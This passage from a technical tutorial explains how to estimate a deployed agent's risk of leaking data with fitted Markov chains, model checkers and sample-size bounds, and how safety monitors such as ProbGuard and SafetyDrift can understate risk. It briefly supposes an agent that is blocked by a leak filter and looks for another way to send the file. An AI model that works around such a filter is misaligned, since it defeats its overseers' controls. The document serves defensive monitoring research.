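The method is no use for a chain as small as the invented one, because neither log contains a count of 1 and so the estimated missing mass is zero in every row. A fuller version of the method also corrects the counts of events that did occur, replacing a count of r with (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ, where nᵣ is the number of kinds of event seen exactly r times. In the 100-run log, one move from D has a count of 6 and none has a count of 7, so the correction would change the count of leaks from six to zero. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, which covers the method's use for word sequences, warns that gaps like this give absurd values unless one first smooths the nᵣ.

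Good–Turing estimation is useful when there are many kinds of event and most are rare, as in a log that records each combination of command and file type. But *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the estimate stays biased, no matter how long the sequence is, when a chain has many states and tends to linger in each. An agent that repeats every command several times leaves few events with a count of 1, so the log looks more complete than it is.

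Counting by run avoids this. If 12 kinds of move each occur in only one of 100 runs, the next run should contain about 0.12 new kinds on average, so the chance that it contains any is at most about 12%. *Automata from Agent Traces* deletes moves seen only once, which would remove this evidence. The estimate does not measure how much of the new behaviour is unsafe, so it is better suited to deciding whether to collect more runs than to estimating P(W, U).

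### Choosing and reporting the assumptions

Analysts should choose the support, the set of transitions that can have nonzero probability, before looking at the counts. A transition's probability should be fixed at zero only if the label definitions exclude it, as with D→W, or if something in the system prevents it. For example, W→U could be fixed at zero if the agent's tools could not read a file and send it in the same step.

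Choosing α is harder. A common method is to fit the chain with several values and keep the one that best predicts runs held back from the fitting. The result depends mostly on common transitions, and if the log contains no leaks, the held-back runs can only support a lower probability of leaks. It is better to base α on what is known about earlier versions of the agent or similar agents. Without such knowledge, a small α at least keeps the invented counts well below the real ones, but a low risk estimate that results from it is not evidence of safety.

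The abstraction also affects how much smoothing adds to the estimated risk. Suppose we split D in the ten-run log into two states, each with two of the four runs and no moves between them. Each new state receives its own imaginary leak, so with α = 1 the estimated risk rises from 6.9% to 11.5% without any new data. Anyone comparing a coarse chain with a fine one should check how much of the difference comes from smoothing.

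A published estimate should come with the raw counts, the excluded moves and the reason for each exclusion, the constant, and the results under a few alternatives. For the ten-run log, an accurate summary would be "no leaks in ten runs; estimated risk between 0% and 14%, depending on the assumptions". If an operator accepts a risk of at most 5%, the log cannot show whether the agent meets that limit.

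### States with no visits

For a state that no run visited, the frequency estimate is 0/0. This does not affect the result in an unsmoothed chain, because the chain cannot reach the state. Smoothing can make the state reachable, and its empty row then affects the result.

Suppose we add a state P, "passwords read", which an agent can enter only from W and which leads to P, F or U. None of the ten runs in the log visited P. Smoothing gives each of the three moves from P a probability of 1/3, so the model predicts that half of all runs that enter P end in a leak. With α = 1 and no direct move from W to U, the overall risk is 10.3%, but the part that comes from paths through P isn't based on any observed behaviour.

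More data of the same kind may not improve the estimates for every state, because the chain may never visit some states. Hao and colleagues show that if transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, a longer sample does not improve the guaranteed accuracy for the worst-estimated state. For a chain with k states, the worst-case Kullback–Leibler error stays at log k, the same as from guessing that all moves are equally likely.

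Developers can instead set tasks that lead the agent into P, or merge P with D if they have reason to think the two carry similar risks. Failing that, they can calculate the result twice, treating P first as unsafe, which gives 14.1%, and then as safe, which gives 6.4%. Whatever the row's true values, this estimate would stay between those two figures. When an agent is in P, a monitor should report that it has no data for that state.

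Software may leave out an unsafe state that no run visits. In describing ProbGuard's learning procedure, Wang and colleagues define the states as all combinations of the conditions, but their pseudocode collects only the states that appear in the runs. Applied literally to the ten-run log, the pseudocode would produce a chain without U. Smoothing can't add probability to a missing state, so the estimated risk would be 0 whatever the smoothing constant.

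## Calculating the probability of reaching an unsafe state

With the matrix filled in, a line of algebra gives the risk from D. On its next move, an agent in D leaks with probability 0.0375, or stays in D with probability 0.75 and faces the same risk again. If it finishes safely, the risk is over. So

r(D) = 0.0375 + 0.75 · r(D), which gives r(D) = 0.0375 / 0.25 = 0.15.

An agent in W can leak only by moving to D first:

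r(W) = 0.75 · r(W) + 0.10 · r(D), which gives r(W) = 0.015 / 0.25 = 0.06.

A new run therefore has a 6% chance of ending in a leak, and this rises to 15% once the agent has read sensitive data.

### The equations for any chain

The same reasoning gives one equation per state:

- r(s) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- r(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state.
- r(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · r(s′) for every other state, summing over all next states s′.

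The second line gives the equations a unique solution by fixing r(F) at 0. F only leads back to itself, so without that line the third would reduce to r(F) = r(F), which is true of any number. If we set r(F) to x, the other equations give r(D) = 0.15 + 0.85x and r(W) = 0.06 + 0.94x, so x = 1 would imply that every run ends in a leak. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, prove that the solution is unique if the values of the end states are fixed and the chain is certain to eventually leave every other state.

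Software therefore starts by finding the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. It works backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state with an arrow into one, then every state with an arrow into a marked state, until it finds no more. Unmarked states have probability 0. A state has probability 1 if every path from it to a probability-0 state passes through an unsafe state. In the invented chain, the search marks D and then W. Both can also reach F, so their probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

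This search uses only which transitions have nonzero probability. That alone shows that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 from every level in SafetyDrift's chain, and 0 from W and D in the unsmoothed ten-run log.

### The fundamental matrix

For larger chains it is convenient to solve all the equations at once. Let Q be the part of the transition matrix that covers moves among the transient states, and R the part that covers moves from transient to absorbing states. For the invented chain, with the rows in the order W, D and the columns of R in the order F, U:

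Q = [0.75, 0.10; 0, 0.75] and R = [0.15, 0; 0.2125, 0.0375].

If b is the column of R for U, the equations read r = Qr + b. Moving Qr to the left gives (I − Q)r = b, where I is the identity matrix, and so r = (I − Q)⁻¹b. The inverse N = (I − Q)⁻¹ is Kemeny and Snell's *fundamental matrix*. Here it is

N = [4, 1.6; 0, 4].

Each entry of N is the expected number of steps that a run starting in the row's state spends in the column's state, because N = I + Q + Q² + … and each entry of Qᵗ is the probability that the run is in the column's state after t steps. A run that starts in W spends an average of four steps in W and 1.6 in D, which adds up to the 5.6 moves per run in the log.

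Multiplying N by R gives the probability of each ending:

| From | Ends in F | Ends in U |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The 6% for W is the expected number of steps in D, 1.6, times the probability of a leak at each step, 0.0375. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that the formula has the advantage of separating how often an agent visits each state from what is likely to follow. Halving either the expected number of steps in D or the probability of a leak at each step would halve the risk.

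The same study tested its formula for eventual success by simulating 100,000 runs on each of 500 random chains at five sizes, from 5 to 500 states. The simulated and calculated probabilities always differed by less than 5%. That is a loose tolerance, since chance alone would rarely shift a rate based on 100,000 runs by more than half a percentage point. Simulation is still an easy way to catch mistakes in the code.

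### Risk within a limited number of steps

Bounded reachability follows from a recursion. With no steps left, the probability is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. With h steps left, it is still 1 for an unsafe state, and for any other state

r(s, h) = Σ P(s, s′) · r(s′, h − 1).

For the invented chain this becomes

r(D, h) = 0.0375 + 0.75 · r(D, h − 1) and r(W, h) = 0.75 · r(W, h − 1) + 0.10 · r(D, h − 1).

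| Steps | From D | From W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| No limit | 15.0% | 6.0% |

In matrix form, the probabilities for all endings within h steps are (I − Qʰ)NR. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this formula to calculate the probability of success within a step budget. The modeller can also raise the whole transition matrix to the power h and read off the column for U, but this works only if the unsafe state is absorbing. Otherwise, the result is the probability of being in the unsafe state at step h, which omits runs that entered the state and left. For example, an agent that leaves the stove on for 11 minutes and then returns to the kitchen has broken the rule, even though its current state looks safe. The modeller should make such states absorbing before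 calculating.

If an agent has a step limit, its risk is the bounded probability with h set to the number of steps it has left. With a limit of 20 steps, the risk at the start is 5.9%. An agent in D with five steps left has a risk of 11.4%, which is lower than r(D) because the limit may stop the agent before it leaks. If an agent runs until it finishes, its risk is r(s).

The risk over the next few steps can be misleading when the run is likely to last longer. In W, the five-step risk is 2.2%, just over a third of the risk for the whole run. An operator can use it to judge how soon a leak might happen, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to let the agent start.

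### SafetyDrift's matrix

Dhodapkar and Pishori publish the five-level matrix behind SafetyDrift, rounded to two decimals, so anyone can repeat their calculation:

| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
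| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

The recursion gives these probabilities of a violation:

| From | Within 1 step | Within 5 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 26.7% | 53.1% |
| Mild | 13.0% | 45.4% | 65.3% |
| Elevated | 7.0% | 30.4% | 51.6% |
| Critical | 7.0% | 30.4% | 51.6% |

The published five-step figures are 46.3% from mild and 29.5% from critical, and rounding can account for both differences. For example, the probability of jumping from mild to violated could be 0.134, which also rounds to 0.13. With that value, and with the probability of staying in mild lowered to 0.736, the five-step figure from mild is 46.3%.

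Of the 45.4% probability of a violation from mild, about 39 percentage points come from runs that jump straight to "violated" and only 6.5 from runs that pass through a higher level first. Elevated and critical have the same 7% chance of a violation per step, so moving between them doesn't change the predicted risk. Because the matrix pools all the tasks, the estimated probability of a violation within ten steps is slightly higher for a safe run than for a critical one.

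The average number of steps to a violation from a given state is the sum of that state's row in the fundamental matrix N. Using the rounded entries, this is about 14 steps from safe, elevated and critical, and 11 from mild. The actual runs averaged 8.3 steps, so many of the violations in the model come after a typical run would have ended.

### Asking a model checker

A probabilistic model checker is a program that does these calculations from a written description of the chain. The most widely used are PRISM and Storm. In PRISM's language, the keyword "dtmc" announces a discrete-time chain, and the invented one takes a few lines:

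```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 = W, 1 = D, 2 = F, 3 = U
  [] s=0 -> 300/400:(s'=0) + 40/400:(s'=1) + 60/400:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> 120/160:(s'=1) + 34/160:(s'=2) + 6/160:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
label "unsafe" = (s=3);
```

Each line that starts with square brackets gives the moves from one state, except the last, which gives the moves from both end states. The symbol s′ means the next state. Storm can read the same file.

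The question itself is a formula in PCTL, the logic for probabilistic requirements. F stands for "eventually", G for "always" and the exclamation mark for "not":

- `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` asks for the probability of ever reaching U. The answer is 0.06.
- `P=? [ F<=5 "unsafe" ]` asks for the probability within five steps. The answer is 0.022.
- `P<0.05 [ F<=10 "unsafe" ]` asks whether the probability within ten steps is below 0.05. The answer is yes, since it is 0.045.
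- `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]` asks for the probability of never reaching U. The answer is 0.94.

ProbGuard uses the last form. Wang and colleagues start from a safety rule, written in an older logic without probabilities, that no possible path reaches an unsafe state. In the invented chain, that rule is false from both W and D, so it can't show which state is riskier. Their monitor therefore uses PRISM to calculate the probability of following a safe path.

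In the household tests, these queries took 430 milliseconds per decision on average. The chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the answer for every state beforehand and store it. This cut the delay to between 5 and 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and 28 milliseconds for models with 16 states. SafetyDrift's monitor, which also looks up stored probabilities, takes less than 0.001 milliseconds. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute their speed advantage over ProbGuard to using formulas instead of a model checker. But once the answers are stored, the method used to calculate them no longer affects the delay, so the remaining gap must come from other differences between the programs.

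### Deadlines

Some rules require an agent to act before a deadline, which PCTL can express. An example in PRISM's lecture material says that if a message is sent, the probability that it is delivered within ten steps is at least 0.95. But this limit applies to each message separately. If a run sends 20 messages and each independently has a 5% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is 64%. To calculate the probability that a run ever misses a deadline, the model's states must include the time left.

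The counter that Wang and colleagues add for ProbGuard's traffic-light rule does this. It is an automaton that runs alongside the chain, and it works for any rule of the form "whenever the trigger occurs, the response must follow within K steps". Its states are "idle", "wait(K)" down to "wait(0)", and "violation", and it moves as follows:

1. In idle, it moves to wait(K) if the trigger holds and the response does not.
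2. In any waiting state, it returns to idle if the response occurs.
3. If the response does not occur, wait(i) becomes wait(i − 1).
4. If the response does not occur in wait(0), the automaton enters "violation" and stays there.

In the combined model, called the *product*, the automaton updates according to the conditions that hold in the chain's new state. Missing the deadline means reaching an absorbing state, so the reachability equations apply unchanged.

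For the traffic-light rule, K is 100 control cycles and the response is a speed above 0.5 metres per second. If a waiting car had a 3% chance of moving off in each cycle, it would miss the deadline with probability 0.97¹⁰¹, or about 4.6%.

The exponent is 101 because the automaton, as published, accepts a response one cycle after the deadline. It enters wait(100) when the trigger occurs, reaches wait(0) after 100 more cycles, and checks once more before reporting a violation. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a ten-second limit, but the study's rule on stopping at a red light has K = 2, so the same error extends the deadline from two cycles to three. Starting the countdown at K − 1 would correct it.

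The formal rule requires the car to move off within ten seconds of the trigger whatever happens next, so a driver would break it by waiting for a slow pedestrian who steps out after the light turns green. The model checker calculates the probability of breaking the rule as written, and only a person can notice that the rule is wrong.

### When a solver stops too early

PRISM solves large sets of equations by repeated approximation, because direct methods such as Gaussian elimination do not scale well. The simplest such method, value iteration, applies the recursion for bounded reachability with more and more steps. Since r(s, h) rises towards r(s) as h grows, the solver can continue until the values hardly change. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the program stops by default when successive values differ by less than one part in a million, and reports an error if this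 takes more than 10,000 iterations.

The recursion can change very little at each step while still far from the answer. Suppose the agent in D changes state as rarely as the cars in ProbGuard's driving tests, staying in D with probability 0.99999 at each step, and that 15% of its departures still lead to U. The true risk is 0.15, as before, but the first step of the recursion adds only 0.0000015, and each later step adds slightly less. After about 40,500 steps, the increase falls below 0.000001, and a solver that uses this as an absolute threshold stops and returns 0.05, a third of the true risk.

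In general, the computed risk in such a state falls short of the true risk by roughly the last increase divided by the probability of leaving the state. Here that is 0.000001/0.00001, or 0.1. The error always makes the agent look safer than it is, because the recursion approaches the true risk from below.

PRISM would reach its iteration limit on this calculation and report an error. The Jacobi method, which PRISM offers for Markov chains, divides by the probability of leaving each state, as in the calculation of r(D) above, so a long stay in one state adds no extra iterations. It helps less when an agent circles among several states for a long time.

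Haddad and Monmege give an example of such circling with 21 states in a row. A run starts in the middle and must make ten moves in the same direction to reach an end, but after each of the first nine moves it has a 50% chance of returning to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of finishing at a given end is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten iterations and returned 0.000977. When it measured the change relative to the current value, it stopped after 780 iterations and returned 0.198. In both cases, it reported that the calculation had converged.

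In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues ran a 41-state example from the same work. The correct answer was again 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.194 and MRMC, another model checker, returned 0. They also found inaccuracies in standard benchmarks. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that the ordinary method does reach the accuracy it is set to on most case studies. The output looks the same when it doesn't, so these errors are easy to miss.

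Lowering the threshold helps but does not guarantee an accurate answer. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, tried a small model with a true value of 0.75. PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with a threshold of 10⁻⁸. A user who did not know the true value could not have told how far off either answer was.

*Interval iteration* solves this by approaching the answer from both sides. After the states with probability 0 or 1 have been fixed, it applies the same equations to two sets of starting values:

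- The lower values start at 0. After h steps, they give the probability that the run has already reached an unsafe state.
- The upper values start at 1. After h steps, they give the probability that the run has not yet ended safely.

The true risk always lies between the lower and upper values, and the gap between them is the probability that the run is still undecided. In the original invented chain, the interval for D is 11.4% to 35.2% after five steps and 14.95% to 15.27% after 20, and the gap falls below one in a million after 49. If F had not been fixed at 0 first, its upper value would have stayed at 1 and the gap would never have closed.

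On the 21-state example, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 steps and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Quatmann and Katoen's model needed about 300,000 iterations. They developed a variant that took about 20% less time on average across their benchmarks. PRISM offers interval iteration through the switch `-intervaliter`.

The interval also shows when a yes-or-no question has no reliable answer yet. If a rule requires a risk below 5% and the interval runs from 4.8% to 5.1%, the result should be "unknown", as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) specifies. The interval covers only error in solving the equations, not error in the matrix.

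Most agent chains are small enough to solve without iterating. Even the product for the traffic-light rule has at most 1,648 states, and an ordinary computer can solve that many equations directly in about a second, however rarely the chain changes state.

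## When a fitted chain tells more than counting bad runs

The 6% risk calculated for a new run equals the share of logged runs that leaked, 6 out of 100. If every run in a log is complete and starts in the same state, an unsmoothed chain always gives a risk from that state equal to the fraction of runs that ended unsafe. Anyone who needs only that number can count the unsafe runs without fitting a chain.

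Counting outcomes in this way is called direct, or Monte Carlo, estimation. *Statistical model checking* applies it to requirements written in a formal logic. The software runs the system many times, checks each run against the requirement, and either reports the share of runs that meet it or tests whether that share is above a limit. The method needs a way to tell bad runs from good ones, but it doesn't need transition probabilities.

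### Why the two numbers agree

Let n be the number of runs and nₛ the number of departures from state s. The average number of steps a run spends in s is v(s) = nₛ/n. In the invented log, v(W) = 400/100 = 4 and v(D) = 160/100 = 1.6.

Every step in a state is either the start of a run or the result of a move into that state, including a move from the state back to itself. The averages therefore satisfy a balance equation for every state t that is not an end state:

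v(t) = start(t) + Σ v(s) · p̂(s, t),

where start(t) is 1 for the start state and 0 for any other. The equation holds because v(s) · p̂(s, t) = (nₛ/n) · (nₛₜ/nₛ) = nₛₜ/n, which is the average number of moves from s to t per run. For the invented log, the two equations are

v(W) = 1 + 4 · 0.75 = 4 and v(D) = 4 · 0.10 + 1.6 · 0.75 = 1.6.

The expected visits in the fitted chain, which are the entries of the fundamental matrix, satisfy the same equations. There is only one solution, because every state in the log belongs to a run that ended, so the chain cannot get stuck before reaching an end state. The averages in the log must therefore equal the chain's expected visits. Multiplying them by the probabilities of moving to U gives the risk:

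r(start) = Σ v(s) · p̂(s, U) = Σ nₛᵤ/n = (runs that ended in U)/n.

The last step works because each unsafe run makes exactly one move into U.

Learning a chain to estimate this one probability therefore takes no more runs than estimating it directly. The two estimates are equal, so any guarantee about the error of one applies to the other. A chain that must be accurate for many questions at once needs more data, because its rarely visited states then matter too.

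### A correct total does not validate the model

The proof uses only counts, so it holds even if the agent is not Markov. If the agent leaked only on its third step in D, the chain would still give 6%. The choice of states doesn't affect the total either. Suppose we merge W and D into a single state, "running". It has 560 departures, of which 460 return to it, 94 go to F and 6 go to U, so the risk is still 6/(94 + 6), or 6%. The merged chain gives the correct total even though it assigns the same risk before and after the agent reads sensitive data. If a developer reports that a fitted chain reproduces the observed rate of violations, this shows only that the arithmetic is correct.

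That check is still worth doing, because if an unsmoothed chain does not reproduce the observed fraction, the analyst may have included unfinished runs, deleted rare transitions or left out the safe ending. SafetyDrift's chain, which has no safe ending, would fail the check.

### Predictions from the middle of a run

A monitor needs the risk from the agent's current state. For D, the chain gives 15%, and so does counting, since 6 of the 40 runs that entered D leaked. The chain has no extra data here, because those 40 are the only runs that visited D.

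The two methods give different estimates when runs reach the same state by different routes. Suppose that ten of the 100 runs opened a shared folder just before they left W, and we give that step its own label, S. Five of these runs then moved to D and five finished safely. None of the ten leaked, so counting gives a 0% risk from S. The chain gives 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%, because it assumes that an agent in D is equally likely to leak however it got there. It therefore estimates the leak rate from all 40 runs that entered D, including the 35 that never opened the folder.

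No run in the log went from S to D to U. The chain forms that path by combining moves from different runs, which helps when a harm is rare. But each move must appear in at least one run. In the ten-run log without a leak, the unsmoothed chain gives 0%, as counting does. A path combined from different runs may also be impossible. If only accounts without external email can open the shared folder, the true risk from S is zero.

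The total stays at 6% because the chain only redistributes the leaks among the routes. Of the 35 runs that entered D without opening the folder, 6 (17%) leaked, and the chain's estimate for this route is 15%.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much this sharing of data improves accuracy. They analysed a simple form of temporal difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method, that gives the same answers as a fitted chain. They proved that, for large logs from a true Markov chain, the method's mean squared error at a state s divided by that of direct counting approaches a number C(s) between 0 and 1. C(s) is a weighted average over the states that a run may visit from s onwards. The quantity averaged is the share of all visits to each state that come from runs that have already passed through s. The weights are larger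 for states that the agent visits often after s and for states where the next move changes the expected outcome a lot.

For W and D in the invented log, every share is 1, so the chain offers no gain over counting. For S, only an eighth of the visits to D come from runs that passed through S, and C(S) is about 0.20. The chain's mean squared error is therefore about a fifth of counting's, roughly what counting would achieve with five times as many runs through S. The chain can improve comparisons between states even more. In a simulated chain with 120 steps, Cheikhi and Russo found an error about five times smaller for single states and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two states. The two estimates being compared share the same later states, so their errors largely cancel.

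This gain depends on the Markov property. If agents that come through the shared folder are more careful in D, 7.5% is too high, and more data will not correct it. Giving "D reached through S" its own label would remove the bias but also the gain, since the estimate would again rest on five runs without a leak. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance the bias against the gain when choosing states from data.

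### Step limits and changes to the agent

With a step limit, the two methods can give different estimates even at the start of a run. Suppose all six leaking runs in the invented log went W, W, D, D, U. The table of counts can stay the same, because the other 94 runs can supply the remaining moves. Counting then shows that 6% of runs leak within five steps, but the chain still gives 2.2% because it spreads the leaks over early and late steps. For complete runs, counting is the better method here because it requires no assumptions about timing.

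The chain becomes useful when the step limit is longer than the logged runs. If the developers stopped every run after five steps and now want to allow 20, they cannot count how many runs would leak between steps 6 and 20. They can use the chain to estimate that number, but only by assuming that the agent behaves at step 15 as it did at step 4.

A chain can also predict the effect of changing one part of the system. Suppose the developers add a filter that blocks half of all attempts to send sensitive data. Halving the six leaks gives a risk of 3%, which is right if a blocked agent gives up and the run ends safely. If the agent instead returns to D and may try again, P(D, U) falls to 0.01875 and P(D, D) rises to 0.76875. The risk from D is then 0.01875/0.23125, or 8.1%, and the risk from W is 3.2%.

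This assumes that the rest of the matrix stays the same. An agent that receives an error message may look for another way to send the file, and the old log can't show how often it would do so. The developers could find out by starting test runs in D with the filter switched on. That would update the row for D without waiting for the 40% of ordinary runs that reach D. A changed mix of tasks is harder to handle because it can alter every row.

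### Two studies that compared the methods

*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared learned chains with statistical model checking on conventional systems. The systems included some randomly generated chains and six standard PRISM models, among them protocols for anonymous web browsing and contract signing. The researchers learned chains with a variant of ALERGIA and with a genetic algorithm, which generates many ways of merging states and repeatedly recombines those that best balance fit against size. In each comparison, every method had the same time limit, which ranged from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The researchers measured each estimate's error as a fraction of the true probability.

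Statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than the learned chains. The learned chains did well for systems with few states, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off for larger ones. A longer 2018 version of the study by Wang and co-authors gives figures for the contract-signing protocol. Across four probabilities close to one half, statistical model checking was off by at most 0.025 and the learned chains by at most 0.039.

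The largest qualitative failure involved a step limit. In a protocol where computers elect a leader, the true probability that a leader has been elected jumps twice as the number of rounds increases. The learned chains gave a smooth curve that was badly wrong for limits of three, four and five rounds, while the direct estimates matched the true values. Wang and co-authors suspect that the algorithms merged states that should have stayed separate. That would blur the timing, just as the invented chain blurs the timing of leaks that all happen on the fourth move.

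Neither method worked for very rare events. For a data-transfer protocol, the learned chains gave probabilities of zero, and direct estimation also failed because the sampled runs were unlikely to contain the event.

The equal time limits put learned chains at a greater disadvantage here than they would with agents. Simulating a protocol is fast, so the time spent on learning could have produced many more runs. An agent's runs cost money and may take minutes each, while fitting a small chain to hand-chosen states takes almost no time. A fairer comparison for agents gives both methods the same number of complete runs, and they then estimate the overall risk equally well.

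Wang and colleagues also included two systems that they could not restart many times, which ruled out statistical model checking. One was a water-treatment plant, where they learned chains for three sensors from a single long recording. On data from another day, the chains gave each reading an average probability of at least 0.97. The readings change slowly, which makes them easy to predict, so this is weak evidence of how well a chain would model an agent. Developers can usually restart an agent, so they can usually use statistical model checking instead.

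A second comparison, in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found neither method clearly more accurate. It compared a model learned with ALERGIA against the raw runs arranged in a tree, which amounts to direct estimation. The runs came from a simulated slot machine whose player chooses which reel to spin. The 61 test questions each concerned the highest probability that any strategy could achieve, so the equality between the chain's estimate and the count does not apply.

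In the three-round game, direct estimation from a log of 40,000 symbols wrongly gave a probability of 0 or 1 for nine questions. The learned model made no such mistake. Direct estimation had the most trouble with events whose true probabilities were between 0.002 and 0.03, which it put at zero, while the learned model's estimates were close to the true values. But the learned model also gave probabilities of 0.001 to 0.01 to some events that could not happen. In safety work, such errors cause false alarms, which are usually less dangerous than estimating a real risk as zero.

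Answering all 61 questions took a few seconds with the learned model and several hours with the tree. Mao and colleagues caution that they did direct estimation very inefficiently, which exaggerates the gap. They still expect the learned model to save time when many questions are answered from the same log.

### Choosing between them

Counting bad runs is enough to estimate the risk of a whole run under the conditions in which the developers collected the log, or the risk within a step limit that the logged runs cover. For a state in the middle of a run, if enough logged runs visited it to give the precision the operator needs, the share of those runs that ended unsafe is a safer estimate than the fitted chain's, because it does not depend on the Markov property.

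A fitted chain is more useful than counting bad runs when too few runs visited the state, when the step limit is longer than the logged runs, or when one part of the system has changed. Where many runs are available, direct counts provide a check on the chain's estimates. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the count is more reliable, and the chain's states need revising before its estimates can be relied on elsewhere.

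## How many runs are needed, and how small errors grow

Six leaks in 100 runs could come from an agent that leaks 4% of the time and had bad luck, or from one that leaks 10% of the time and had good luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance is likely to carry the observed share from the true rate. If the runs are independent, the share is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of runs n satisfies

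n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Computer scientists call a guarantee of this form a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct". *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the formula to choose how many runs to sample from a chain with unknown probabilities, and it adds a separate allowance for the error from cutting runs off at a fixed length. At 95% confidence, where δ = 0.05, the formula gives these margins:

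| Runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.25 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 185 | ±0.10 |
| 738 | ±0.05 |
| about 18,450 | ±0.01 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, so it has to allow for a rate of 50%, where shares vary most. Massart's bound takes the observed share p̂ into account:

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − p̂| − ⅔ε)²].

For a share near 6% and a margin of ±0.05, it requires 250 runs instead of 738. Once the runs are complete, an exact binomial interval is usually better still. It contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. For six leaks in 100 runs, this interval is 2.2% to 12.6%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0% to 20%.

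### When no run has gone wrong

An agent with violation rate p completes n runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a violation, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The upper limit on p is then 26% for ten runs and 9.5% for thirty. Showing that p is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a violation. The upper limit is approximately 3/n.

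If one of the runs contains a violation, the total needed rises to about 4,740. Even agents that meet the limit will often have a violation. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one in 2,995 runs, and at 0.01% the chance is still 26%. Developers who plan on seeing no violations therefore need an agent that is much safer than the limit they want to demonstrate.

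A chain can reduce the number of runs needed if every violation has to pass through a rarely visited state. Suppose developers know that 2% of runs enter such a state. Then 59 clean runs started in that state are enough to show that fewer than 5% of the runs that enter it go wrong, which puts the overall rate below 0.1%. This works only if there is no other route to a violation and the agent behaves the same way when a tester puts it in the state as when it gets there by itself.

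### Why D supplies 40 observations, not 160

The row for D in the invented log has 160 departures, but the estimate r(D) = 15% depends on only 40 outcomes. In terms of the counts,

r(D) = (6/160) / (40/160) = 6/40.

The 120 moves from D back to D cancel out of the estimate because they show how long agents stay in D, not how they leave. If the agents had stayed ten times as long, the log would contain 1,600 moves from D, but the estimate would still come from six leaks and 34 safe finishes. The exact interval for 6 out of 40 is 5.7% to 29.8%. Treating all 160 visits as separate trials would roughly halve the interval's width without justification.

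The repeated visits to D do help estimate the chance of a leak within a limited number of steps. The estimate for the next move uses all 160 departures from D, and the estimate for the next five steps depends on both how long agents stay in D and how they leave.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. But logs often contain several runs of each task, and tasks differ in difficulty and in the files they involve, so an agent that leaks on its first attempt at a task may well leak on its second.

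Suppose the invented log came from 20 tasks with five runs each, and that four leaks occurred on one task and two on another. Five runs make ten pairs, so there are 200 pairs of runs that share a task. Both runs leaked in 7 of these pairs, or 3.5%. Independent runs would give 0.06², or 0.36%. The correlation between two runs of the same task is therefore about

ρ = (0.035 − 0.0036) / (0.06 · 0.94) ≈ 0.56.

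With m runs per task, n runs give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs on the same task. Here, five runs on each of 20 tasks give about as much information as 31 independent runs. Running 100 different tasks once each would have given a much better estimate of the risk on a new task. But if the agent will only ever perform these 20 tasks, repeating them is the right way to measure its risk.

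*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if repeated runs share a hidden condition, the chance that all k succeed is at least as high as the formula for independent runs predicts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than it predicts. A large gap between the observed and predicted figures suggests that the runs are dependent. For example, if each run independently has a 6% chance of a leak, 50 runs have a 95% chance of at least one. But if the agent always leaks on 6% of tasks and never on the others, 50 runs of one randomly chosen task have only a 6% chance of any leak.

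According to the same study, runs sampled at temperature 0 may not be independent. At this setting, a language model picks its most likely output almost every time. Wang and colleagues ran ProbGuard's household agent at temperature 0, so their 30 runs of a task may provide much less information than 30 independent runs.

### Small errors in a state that the agent rarely leaves

A small error in the transition matrix can cause a large error in the calculated risk. Bazille and co-authors, whose 2020 theorems Wang and colleagues use for ProbGuard, give an example with three states. The system stays in the first state for a long time. At each step it has a probability τ of moving to the second state and the same probability of moving to the third, so it reaches each of them half the time.

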